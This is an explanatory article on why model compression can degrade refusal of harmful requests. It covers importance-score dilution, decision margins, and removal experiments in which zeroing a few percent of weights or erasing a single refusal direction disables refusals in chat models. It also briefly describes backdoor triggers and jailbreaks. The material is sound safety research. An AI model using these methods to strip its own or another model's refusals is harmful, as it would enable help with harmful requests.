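# Model parts that matter little on average but control rare safety behavior

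## What counts as an important part, and which behaviors are rare

Developers often compress a trained language model before release so that it uses less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested a copy of the small chat model Llama-3.2-3B that stores each weight in 4 bits. The copy scored the same as the original on how closely its answers matched reference answers, but its refusal rate for harmful requests was about 21 percentage points lower.

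One possible explanation is that a trained network contains parts that contribute little to ordinary answers but a great deal to refusals, and that compression damaged those parts because it preserves what matters on average. Another is that compression slightly disturbed the whole network, and refusal was the behavior most easily disrupted by small changes. Choosing between these explanations depends a good deal on what "part", "important" and "rare" mean.

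### The parts of a network

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every input. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by its own weight and adds the products, so with two inputs it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It then usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers that neurons and other parts produce while processing an input are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. Even a large weight therefore has no effect on an input for which the number it multiplies is zero.

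Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain a set of attention heads and a block of neurons. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from other tokens. This is how the model's internal record of the word "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so a researcher can switch one off without stopping the others. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total.

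Some models replace the block of neurons in a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) studies one such model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Each of its expert layers has 256 experts, from which the router picks 8 per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. An expert that the router picks only for an unusual kind of text could go unused for almost an entire test set.

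A component is any part of a network that someone can remove or change separately, whether a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, an expert or a direction in the activations. A direction is a particular combination of many neurons' values, and it is sometimes a more useful unit than a physical part. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of methods for studying networks from the inside, defines a feature as a direction of this kind. One neuron can take part in several unrelated features. Researchers can remove a direction by subtracting that combination of values from the activations.

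### Ablation and average importance

Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig ablated the attention heads of two models, one for translation and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each head a switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. They then turned off one head at a time, ran the model on a test set, and measured how far the score moved from the intact model's. Sorting the heads by that difference gives a ranking.

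There are several ways to choose a neutral value. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is an arbitrary value for the network. If a head's output normally stays close to 5, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, and some of the resulting damage comes from how unusual that value is. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on a different, contrasting input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the model's error.

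It is feasible to test 1,152 heads one by one but not billions of weights, so compression methods rely on an importance score. The score estimates how much the model's error or output would change if a component were removed, usually averaged over a set of inputs. Such scores can take very little computation. One popular score for weights only multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives.

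Any ranking of components by importance depends on the task and inputs used to measure it, and a different set of inputs can give a different order. Michel and colleagues raised this concern about their own experiment, so they repeated it on a second set of texts. Redundancy also affects rankings. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot. A low rank can therefore mean that a component has a substitute, that it is useless, or that the sample contained no inputs on which it matters.

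### Three ways to compress a model

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, heads or layers. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a typical method for zeroing individual weights. The method scores each weight's importance, compares the weights that feed into the same output, and zeroes the lowest-scoring share, often half. A stricter variant allows at most two nonzero weights in every run of four, a pattern that some graphics chips can process faster. The scores depend on calibration data, a sample of text that a compression method uses to measure what to keep. *EPTS* (2026), a later pruning paper, describes the standard sample as 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each (about 262,000 tokens in total) from C4, a large collection of web pages. Presumably very few of those tokens belong to harmful requests addressed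 to a chat assistant.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7 (Hugging Face, *Quantization concepts*), so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. Small groups of weights share a scale. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) uses groups of 64 weights and, at 4 bits, sets the scale to the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7. If that value is 0.70, the scale is 0.10. A weight of 0.23 becomes 0.23 / 0.10 = 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the model uses 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 when it runs. A weight of 0.04 in the same group becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0 and has the same effect as pruning that weight.

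Plain rounding needs no calibration data, but the more elaborate methods do, including AWQ and GPTQ, which produced the Llama copy in the opening case. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim that most of them share, which is to keep each layer's output on the calibration text as close as possible to its output before compression, measured by the average squared difference. GPTQ does this by adjusting for rounding errors, and AWQ does it by searching for better scales and cut-off points. Because the method, the bit width and the calibration text all affect the result, one original model can have many compressed copies that behave differently. Each copy, made with one method and one setting, is called a build.

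Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. In the classical version, which Song and Zheng (2026) review in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives one continuation 70% and another 20%, the student learns both figures, whereas ordinary training would reward only the token that came next in the text. Another version needs less compute and trains the student to imitate the teacher's written answers. Distillation can also be combined with other methods. *UNICOMP*, a comparison of compression techniques by von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), describes a common recipe that first prunes a large model and then trains what remains with the original as its teacher. Distillation is harder to describe as damage to particular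 components than pruning or quantization is, because training changes weights throughout the student, which may share none with its teacher to begin with. A student may lack a rare behavior if the training texts gave it no chance to learn it.

### The usual checks

After compressing a model, researchers most often report two kinds of number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next; perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

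perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity is better. A compressed model with perplexity near the original's predicts ordinary text about as well. Researchers usually measure perplexity on passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

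Aggregate accuracy is the share of correct answers over a whole test set, with every item counted equally. *EPTS* uses seven standard tasks, including yes/no questions about a passage, common-sense sentence completion and school science questions. Sun and colleagues also report an average over seven tasks. Researchers added such tasks partly because perplexity alone seemed insufficient. But accuracy on these tasks is still an average over ordinary inputs, and none of the seven tasks requires the model to refuse anything.

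### Rare behaviors and how to measure them

A behavior is "rare" here if it seldom comes up in the inputs that calibration and checking average over. It can still be common in use. For example, someone who wants help with a crime can send only harmful requests, so refusal is the only behavior that matters for that user.

Refusal of harmful requests is the most studied case. The requests often come from AdvBench, a list of 520 short instructions to do something harmful. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the compliance rate is the share that it helps with. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can also be garbled, off topic or too vague to be useful. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) therefore measures harmful compliance separately from non-refusal.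 The distinction matters most for small or heavily compressed models, which produce more replies that neither refuse nor help.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. It is needed alongside the refusal rate because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate and no practical value. It also helps show whether a fall in refusals means that the model has become worse at recognizing harm or that it declines less of everything. The test prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones on the surface, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses 250 safe prompts from a test set called XSTest and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

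Measuring any of these rates requires a way to label each reply, for example as a refusal. The oldest method is a keyword detector, a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas and colleagues' baseline detector searches the first 200 characters of each reply for any of 30 phrases, so it will miss a refusal that starts later or uses other words. The alternatives are a classifier (a second model trained to label replies), a general language model instructed to act as judge, or human readers. Kadadekar used a language model as the main judge and had another relabel a large sample.

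Uncommon classes and minority groups are another kind of rare case, which also applies to networks that produce no text. An image classifier, for example, may have very few examples of some classes, such as an unusual skin disease in a medical collection. The direct measure is accuracy for each class or group of people, with the worst figure reported next to the average. The average alone can miss a problem, because a model that gets every item wrong in a class making up 1% of the test set loses at most one percentage point overall. For chat models, researchers more often use tests of stereotyping such as BBQ, which includes questions that the given text doesn't answer and checks whether the model picks an answer that fits a stereotype. Such tests measure how a model answers questions about a group, not how well it works for members of that group.

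The remaining category is responses to rare triggers. A trigger is a specific word, phrase or visual pattern that switches a network into different behavior, typically because somebody planted the connection in its training data. This planted connection is called a backdoor. To measure its effect, researchers run the same inputs with and without the trigger and compare how often the planted behavior appears. The network performs normally without the trigger, so a test set that lacks it won't reveal the backdoor. Losing the planted behavior in compression may well be welcome, since it is usually harmful. It belongs with the other rare behaviors because it may also depend on components that ordinary inputs hardly use.

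### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the others are false: that such components exist, that ordinary compression harms them disproportionately, and that a given test detects the harm.

To show that an uncompressed network contains a part that matters little on average but controls a rare safety behavior, a researcher has to remove a component and find that ordinary performance barely changes while the rare behavior does. The rare behavior must also change more than it does when other components of the same size are removed. A drop in refusals like the one in the 4-bit Llama copy cannot show this, because quantization alters weights throughout the network at once, so the drop can't be traced to a particular component.

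A method harms refusal disproportionately if it reduces refusal more than it reduces other abilities, or more than an equally large random change to the weights would. A drop in the refusal rate alone is weak evidence of this, because any method, pushed far enough, will ruin refusal along with everything else. Even if refusal depends on a few specific components, pruning might spare their weights because they are large, or the network might have a substitute for them. Refusals could also become less frequent without any such components, through small errors that add up across many layers.

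Whether a loss of refusal is detected depends on the test as much as on the model. A test with no harmful requests will miss even a total loss. If the test has only a few, the measured refusal rate is imprecise, because with 50 prompts a single changed answer moves it by two points. The scoring can also be wrong, since a keyword detector can record a change when a build has only started to phrase its refusals differently.

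## Theory: how an average hides a part that matters rarely

### Dilution

Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs in a data set are rare ones, such as harmful requests, and that the rest are common. The model's average loss (a number for how wrong its outputs are, so lower is better) is then a weighted mixture:

L = (1 − p) · L_common + p · L_rare

Removing a component raises the loss on common inputs by some amount Δ_common and the loss on rare inputs by some amount Δ_rare. The weights p and 1 − p stay the same, so subtracting the loss before the removal from the loss after it gives the component's average importance:

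importance = (1 − p) · Δ_common + p · Δ_rare

If the component matters only on rare inputs, Δ_common is zero and its importance is p · Δ_rare. This holds for any network and any loss, as long as the score is an ordinary average over inputs.

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Removing A raises the loss by 0.01 nats on every input, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing B raises the loss by 5 nats on harmful prompts and changes nothing elsewhere. An increase of 5 nats divides a probability by about 150, so a model that was 95% likely to begin a refusal would be about 0.6% likely to do so. If one input in a thousand is harmful, B's average importance is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 nats, half of A's, so a method that removes the lowest-scoring parts prunes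 B before A. Removing B would barely change perplexity, since an extra 0.005 nats raises a perplexity of 6.00 to 6.03.

B outranks A only when p is above 0.002, the point where 5p = 0.01. If half the inputs were harmful, B would score 2.5 nats, about 250 times as much as A. If none were, B would score zero, the same as a part that does nothing.

Here p is the share of harmful prompts in the calibration data, which the developer chooses, rather than their share in use. In a small sample, p also depends on chance. If one passage in a thousand in the source is harmful, the standard sample of 128 passages contains none with probability 0.999¹²⁸, or about 88%, and B then scores zero. In most of the remaining cases the sample contains exactly one, so p is 1/128 and B scores 0.039, well above A. A developer would need about 3,000 passages for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful passage.

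### SNIP and Wanda

SNIP and Wanda are two widely used scores that avoid testing weights one by one. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, gave each weight an imaginary switch and calculated how quickly the loss changes as the switch begins to turn off. That rate equals the weight times its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the weight), and a single forward and backward pass through the network yields it for every weight at once. Lee and colleagues meant the score for pruning networks before training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, apply it to finished chat models in this form:

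SNIP score = mean over inputs x of | w · ∂L(x)/∂w |

The two versions differ in when they take the absolute value. Lee and colleagues take it after computing the gradient of the whole batch's average loss, so a weight that contributes +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half scores zero, although it matters on all of them. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each input before averaging, which gives the same weight a score of 2. They follow Michel and colleagues, who found this step crucial when scoring attention heads.

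Taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it doesn't prevent dilution. If a weight contributes 5 on one input in a thousand and zero on the others, its mean contribution is 0.005 with or without absolute values.

SNIP can also underrate a part like B for a reason unrelated to p. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a weight, while pruning removes the whole weight. For the usual classification loss, the gradient contains the difference between the model's predicted probability and the correct answer. If the model refuses with 99% probability, that difference is only 0.01, so the gradient can be tiny on the prompts where removing the weight would do the most harm.

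Wanda, the pruning method of Sun and colleagues, needs no gradients. Its score for a weight is

Wanda score = |w| · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

and x₁ to xₙ are the values that the weight's input takes over the n tokens of calibration text. Suppose that one input has the value a on every token, and another has the value a on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the rest. Their norms are a√n and a√(pn), so rarity shrinks the score by the square root of p. At p = 0.001 that is a factor of about 32, where SNIP's mean shrinks by a factor of 1,000. A weight on the rarely active input would have to be 32 times larger to score as high as one on the constantly active input.

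This doesn't make Wanda a safer choice for refusals. Its score contains no term for the loss, so the 5 nats that B is worth don't affect it. Wanda approximately minimizes the change in each layer's output when weights are zeroed, but even a small change in that output can greatly affect a refusal. However, a weight that refusal depends on may receive a large input on every kind of text, and Wanda would then keep it even if the sample contained no harmful prompts.

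The dilution disappears for either score if the calibration data consists of harmful requests and refusals. Wei and colleagues use both scores with such data to look for refusal weights.

### Redundant parts

Better calibration data cannot solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose two attention heads are interchangeable, and removing both would raise the loss on harmful prompts by 5 nats. Ablating one head at a time gives each a score of zero, even if every calibration prompt is harmful. SNIP also scores each weight with all the others in place. A method that scores all heads once and then removes the lowest-scoring ones may well remove both.

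Testing heads in pairs would catch this case, but a model with 1,152 heads has 662,976 pairs, and the tests would still miss a behavior with three substitutes. Michel and colleagues recognized that their single-layer ablations left out the compounding effect of changes in several layers. Because searching every combination was impractical, they also ranked all the heads with a gradient-based score and removed them cumulatively across the whole model. Recomputing the scores after each removal helps, because once the first head is gone, its partner's true importance rises from zero to 5 nats on harmful prompts. However, averaging over ordinary calibration text dilutes the new score too.

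### Margins

Refusals can also fail without any part like B, as the margin account describes. In the simplest way of generating text, a language model picks the most probable next token. The margin, g, is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most probable tokens. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly and changes the margin by Δg. The choice flips when Δg is less than −g, meaning the margin shrinks by more than its original size.

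Suppose one model gives 48% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 44% to one that begins a helpful answer. Its margin is log(0.48/0.44), or about 0.09 nats. Another model gives the same two tokens 90% and 5%, a margin of about 2.9 nats. A disturbance that reduces both margins by 0.5 nats changes the first model's choice but not the second's. So even if compression disturbs every decision equally, the decisions with the smallest margins change first.

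Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, turned this account into a prediction and tested it. The predicted share of choices that flip is

flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ(0) · mean |Δg|

Here ρ(0) is the density of margins near zero, which measures how many choices were almost tied before the shift. The factor of ½ appears because only a shift toward the boundary can flip a choice. The derivation assumes that margins shrink as often as they grow, that the size of a shift does not depend on the margin, and that shifts are small compared with the spread of margins.

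The test covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on five collections of text. The nine kinds of alteration included several forms of quantization and pruning, the removal of whole layers, and random noise. The original and the copy read identical preceding text at every position, so Felicio could compare their next choices directly. On the subset of models with outputs precise enough to measure small margins, the observed flip rate was typically 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted one, depending on the text, with no constant fitted to the data. The symmetry assumption also held up well, with 50.4% of the shifts narrowing the gap in the median copy. The prediction matches the overall flip rate better than it matches individual flips, because about 13% of flips were not swaps between the top two options. In many of these, a third token overtook the leader.

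Felicio also proves a bound that needs none of the three assumptions. If the top choice changes, the total variation between the old and new probabilities (half the sum of the absolute changes) must be at least half the original gap between the top two probabilities. For example, if the top choice has a probability of 60% and the runner-up has 30%, at least 15 percentage points of probability must move for the top choice to change.

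In these tests, compression moved margins 0.915 to 1.005 times as far as random noise of the same overall size, depending on the method, so it did not single out fragile decisions. Thin margins also occur in the routers of mixture-of-experts models. In the two models that Felicio examined, 62–79% of routing decisions were within 0.1 nats of selecting a different expert. Rounding could therefore send a token to different experts without much damage to any expert's weights, although such routing changes accounted for only 7–15% of flips at 4 bits.

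This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the texts were math problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles, with Python code in a follow-up test. None of these collections consists of harmful requests, so the results don't show whether refusals have unusually small margins. The number of flips also doesn't determine how much they matter. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same flip rate on math problems, yet one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. A flip in the first few words of a refusal could presumably change the entire reply.

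### Gradients and curvature of a group

Margins concern single decisions. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a related result for the average loss of a group of inputs, such as photographs of people of one ethnicity. Let d be the change that pruning makes to the weights. The rise in a group's loss, R, satisfies

R ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + ½ · λ · ‖d‖² + a remainder of order ‖d‖³

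where g is the gradient of that group's loss and λ is the largest curvature of its loss. Curvature measures how quickly the slope itself changes as the weights move. The change d is the same for every group, so any difference between the bounds must come from g and λ.

Small groups tend to have large gradients because of how training ends. At a minimum of the average loss the overall gradient is zero, so in the notation of the mixture above

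(1 − p) · g_common + p · g_rare = 0

and the rare group's gradient is (1 − p)/p times as long as the common group's. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, it is nine times as long. Training stops where the two pulls balance, and a small group needs a steeper slope to balance a large one.

Tran and colleagues show that the upper limit on the curvature of a group's loss depends partly on f(1 − f), where f is the probability a classifier assigns to one of its two classes. This term is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where f is 0.5, and about 0.01 when f is 0.99. A group whose members lie near the boundary can therefore have a more sharply curved loss. This explanation nearly restates the margin account.

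One test of these ideas used UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs, and a network that classified ethnicity. The weights with the smallest absolute values were removed, and results were averaged over ten repetitions. Accuracy for the largest group, labeled White and 42% of the images, held steady and even rose at high pruning rates. Accuracy for the group labeled Others, 7% of the images, started lower and fell steeply. Because groups can start at different levels, it makes sense to compare each group's accuracy before and after pruning. *Balancing Act* (2023) uses this measure and counts a pruned model as having low disparate impact when the changes are similar across groups.

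The pattern was less clear in the paper's test of a small network on the same photographs, grouped by age. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 17.9 points after ordinary pruning removed 30% of the weights and 13.4 points after it removed 90%. The bound grows as pruning removes more weights, but the actual disparity doesn't have to.

The theory assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and that training has reached a local minimum. The proof about group size covers two groups, and the curvature result is for a two-way classifier, though Tran and colleagues expect it to extend to more classes. The remainder term may be large when pruning removes most of a network. If a network fits all its training data almost perfectly, the gradients for both groups are near zero, so even a ninefold difference between them is small. The result is harder to apply to chat models because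 developers usually train refusals in a later stage with its own mixture of data, so there may be no single p for which the balance holds. And if a model refuses confidently, both the gradient and the curvature on harmful prompts may be small, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect refusals to be especially fragile.

### Why rare examples need memorization

The results above take a trained network as given. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked why a network would devote capacity to rare cases. In his model, data comes from many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from particular angles. Their frequencies have a long tail, meaning a few are common and a great many are rare. Some of the rare ones will appear exactly once in a training set. A learner memorizes the label of such an example if it predicts the label correctly after training on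 the example but probably would not have without it.

A lone example might come from a subpopulation that will turn up again, or from an outlier that never will. The learner can't tell which, so it has to memorize both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones. Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In its simplest form:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

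The factor τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the nth most common subpopulation is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

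Feldman lists compression among the things that limit memorization, and calculates how such a limit affects groups of different sizes. In the example, two groups each have 5,000 subpopulations, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. If including an example in training can raise the chance of predicting its label correctly by at most one half, the limit adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller group.

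The theorem assumes that subpopulation frequencies are drawn at random from a long-tailed list. The accuracy lost by limiting memorization also depends on how hard it is to guess an example's label from the rest of the data. For realistic data such as images, Feldman also assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for others from the same subpopulation. In later experiments that support the general idea, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from image training sets significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. But according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical data sets.

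The theorem applies to compressed networks because training a network and then compressing it counts as one learning procedure. It shows how much performance would suffer if compression made a network forget lone examples, but not that pruning or quantization makes a network forget them before anything else. The argument also fits rare classes better than refusals. Safety training typically includes many refusals of similar requests, from which a model can learn a general pattern, so memorization may matter mainly for unusual kinds of harmful request.

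### Whether refusal is localized

None of these results shows that a real chat model contains a part like B. The dilution formula describes what happens to such a part if it exists. The margin account doesn't require one. Neither do the results of Tran and colleagues or Feldman, which concern the whole network's behavior and would hold even if every weight contributed a little to every decision.

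In one hypothetical network, a single component supplies all 5 nats that keep the model refusing harmful prompts. In another, 1,000 components supply 0.005 nats each. None of these components has any effect on ordinary text. If the calibration set contains no harmful prompts, they all score zero, and a method that prunes the lowest-scoring components can remove them all. Refusals then collapse in both networks while behavior on ordinary text stays the same, so we can't tell from the collapse whether refusal depended on one component or many.

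Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, propose that refusal may depend on a sharp boundary, so that a small shift in the weights or activations can turn a refusal into compliance. They compared the layers that score high on SNIP and Wanda with the layers where added noise or quantization weakens safety most, and the patterns differed. This would be expected if fragility depends more on how close the model is to the boundary than on a few important weights, but also if such weights exist and the two scores don't identify them well.

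Removing components one at a time would distinguish the two imaginary networks. Removing one particular component from the first would end refusals, while no single removal from the second would raise the loss by more than 0.005 nats.

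## Removal experiments: weights, neurons and experts

A chat model has too many weights to remove one at a time, so researchers pick a group of components that seems important for refusal, switch off the group, and measure refusals and ordinary performance. The result depends heavily on how they pick the group.

### Weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks

Wei and colleagues published an influential experiment of this kind in 2024. They scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat twice, once for its importance on harmful instructions from AdvBench, paired with refusals that the 7B model had written, and once for its importance on ordinary instructions and answers. They took the weights that scored highest on refusals and discarded those that also scored high on ordinary text. They call the remaining weights "safety-critical neurons", although each one is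 a single weight and a neuron has thousands.

When they zeroed the top refusal weights without the subtraction, the smaller model stopped refusing, but its mean accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% to about 35%. Three of the tasks offer two possible answers and three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A model that has lost nearly all its abilities will also fail to refuse, so we learn little about refusal from this result. With the subtraction, zeroing less than 3% of the weights raised compliance with 100 new harmful instructions from 0 to over 90%, while mean accuracy stayed above 50%.

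Wei and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ranks instead of weights. A layer's weights form matrices, tables of numbers that turn a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of which computes one weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies a fixed output pattern by it. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2) computes s = 3x₁ + x₂ and outputs s and 2s, so it is itself a simple matrix. Wei and colleagues call each simple matrix a rank, though in standard mathematics the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of simple matrices that add up to it. Removing a rank can change every weight in the matrix a little, but it deletes only one input-output pattern.

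A matrix in the smaller model has up to 4,096 ranks. Wei and colleagues looked for ranks that contribute most to refusals and don't overlap with those that contribute most to ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 100 ranks, or about 2.5%, again greatly reduced refusals. In one version, the model complied with 71% of the harmful instructions in normal use, while its mean accuracy stayed at 58%. Because accuracy didn't change, this is cleaner evidence than the single-weight result that refusals can be separated from ordinary ability.

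### Weak points of the design

A model with a mean accuracy "above 50%" could still have lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, since the original accuracy was 58% and guessing scores about 37.5%. The mean can also change little when one task gets much worse, because a 24-point drop on one of the six tasks lowers it by only 4 points. All six tasks ask the model to choose between given answers, so they don't test whether it can still write a coherent reply.

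Wei and colleagues used a keyword detector that counted every reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, even nonsense. The figure of over 90% therefore includes an unknown number of useless replies along with the harmful ones.

The small number of evaluation prompts matters less for an effect this large. If a model complies with 90 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The source of the prompts worries me more, because the instructions used to find the weights and those used to test the result both came from AdvBench. Its instructions are short and blunt, and refusals of subtler requests might depend on other weights.

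Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one model family. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) later applied the same kind of subtraction to four chat models, using Wanda scores. In three of them, compliance reached at least 85% while mean accuracy fell by less than 8%. In the fourth, Llama-3-8B, compliance reached 88% and accuracy fell by 13%. The effect therefore extends beyond Llama 2, although Coalson and Hong used the same six tasks and a similar phrase check.

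Wei and colleagues also zeroed a random 10% of the weights, which pushed mean accuracy below 50% and noticeably weakened refusals. Indiscriminate damage therefore harms refusal too, but removing the selected weights ends refusals and reduces accuracy much less. In another test, they froze the top refusal weights and trained the model further on harmless instructions, which tends to erode refusals. After training on 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful instructions if nothing was frozen and 89% if two-thirds of its weights were. Changes elsewhere in the network can evidently override refusal even when these weights stay intact.

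The experiment doesn't show that ordinary pruning would remove the selected weights. The subtraction excludes only the weights that score highest on ordinary text, so a selected weight could fall just below that group and still rank well above the half that a typical pruning method zeroes.

### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the activations instead of a set of weights. They took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, erasing a single direction found this way stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They report that erasing the direction had minimal effect on other capabilities.

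Adding the direction makes the evidence stronger. A removal could end refusals by destroying a general ability that refusal needs, such as understanding the request, but that wouldn't explain why adding the same direction causes refusals.

Later studies found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model tested. Combining the directions in a set in any non-negative proportions gave another direction that controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests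 and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of features, while other features mainly affect how the model words a refusal.

Recognizing harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes earlier work that found separate activation directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing although its activations still represented the request as harmful.

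The original removal result still holds. Coalson and Hong erased a single direction in four models and again saw compliance rise sharply. They conclude that the additional directions do not work as spares. This is possible if refusal depends on all the directions together, so that erasing any one of them is enough to disable it.

Refusal may depend on many weights even if a single direction controls it. Thousands of neurons across many layers could each add a little to that direction, and erasing it everywhere would cancel all their contributions at once. Pruning and quantization change weights, so the existence of a refusal direction isn't enough to predict how easily they would damage refusal.

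### Why estimates of safety neurons differ

Several studies have tried to measure the share of a network that refusal depends on, but their results are hard to compare because they count different things. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues, who compared neurons' activations while models wrote their replies. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looked for safety neurons in the attention layers, separately for each language. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used statistical tests to select neurons for a defense against jailbreaks.

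| Source | What it counts | Share | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | Under 3% | Removed them, which ended most refusals |
| Chen and colleagues | Neurons | About 5% | Intervened on them, which restored 90% of safety behavior |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Rows or columns of attention matrices | 3% cutoff | Removed them, which sharply raised harmful compliance |
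| Zhao and colleagues | Neurons outside the attention layers | About 0.1–0.2% | Held them at fixed values, which caused refusals |

Removing 3% of a model's weights is very different from removing 3% of its whole neurons. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row of a matrix, so the 3% they removed were spread across many neurons.

False positives can inflate an estimate. *Tripwire* counts 1,060,864 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. If none of them responded to harm, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would still flag about 53,000 by chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged neurons to 5%. An older approach trains a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using a layer's activations, then selects the neurons the classifier weights most heavily. With thousands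 of neurons and only a few hundred prompts, many classifiers fit equally well, so a neuron's weight in any one of them may be due to chance.

A neuron can also respond to harmful prompts without being specific to them. *Tripwire* measures this by comparing a neuron's average activation on harmful prompts, harmless instructions and exam questions:

ρ = (exam − harmless) / (harmful − harmless)

If a neuron's average activation is 5 on harmful prompts, 1 on harmless instructions and 4 on exam questions, ρ is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. This neuron is nearly as active on exam questions as on harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues exclude neurons with ρ above 0.5.

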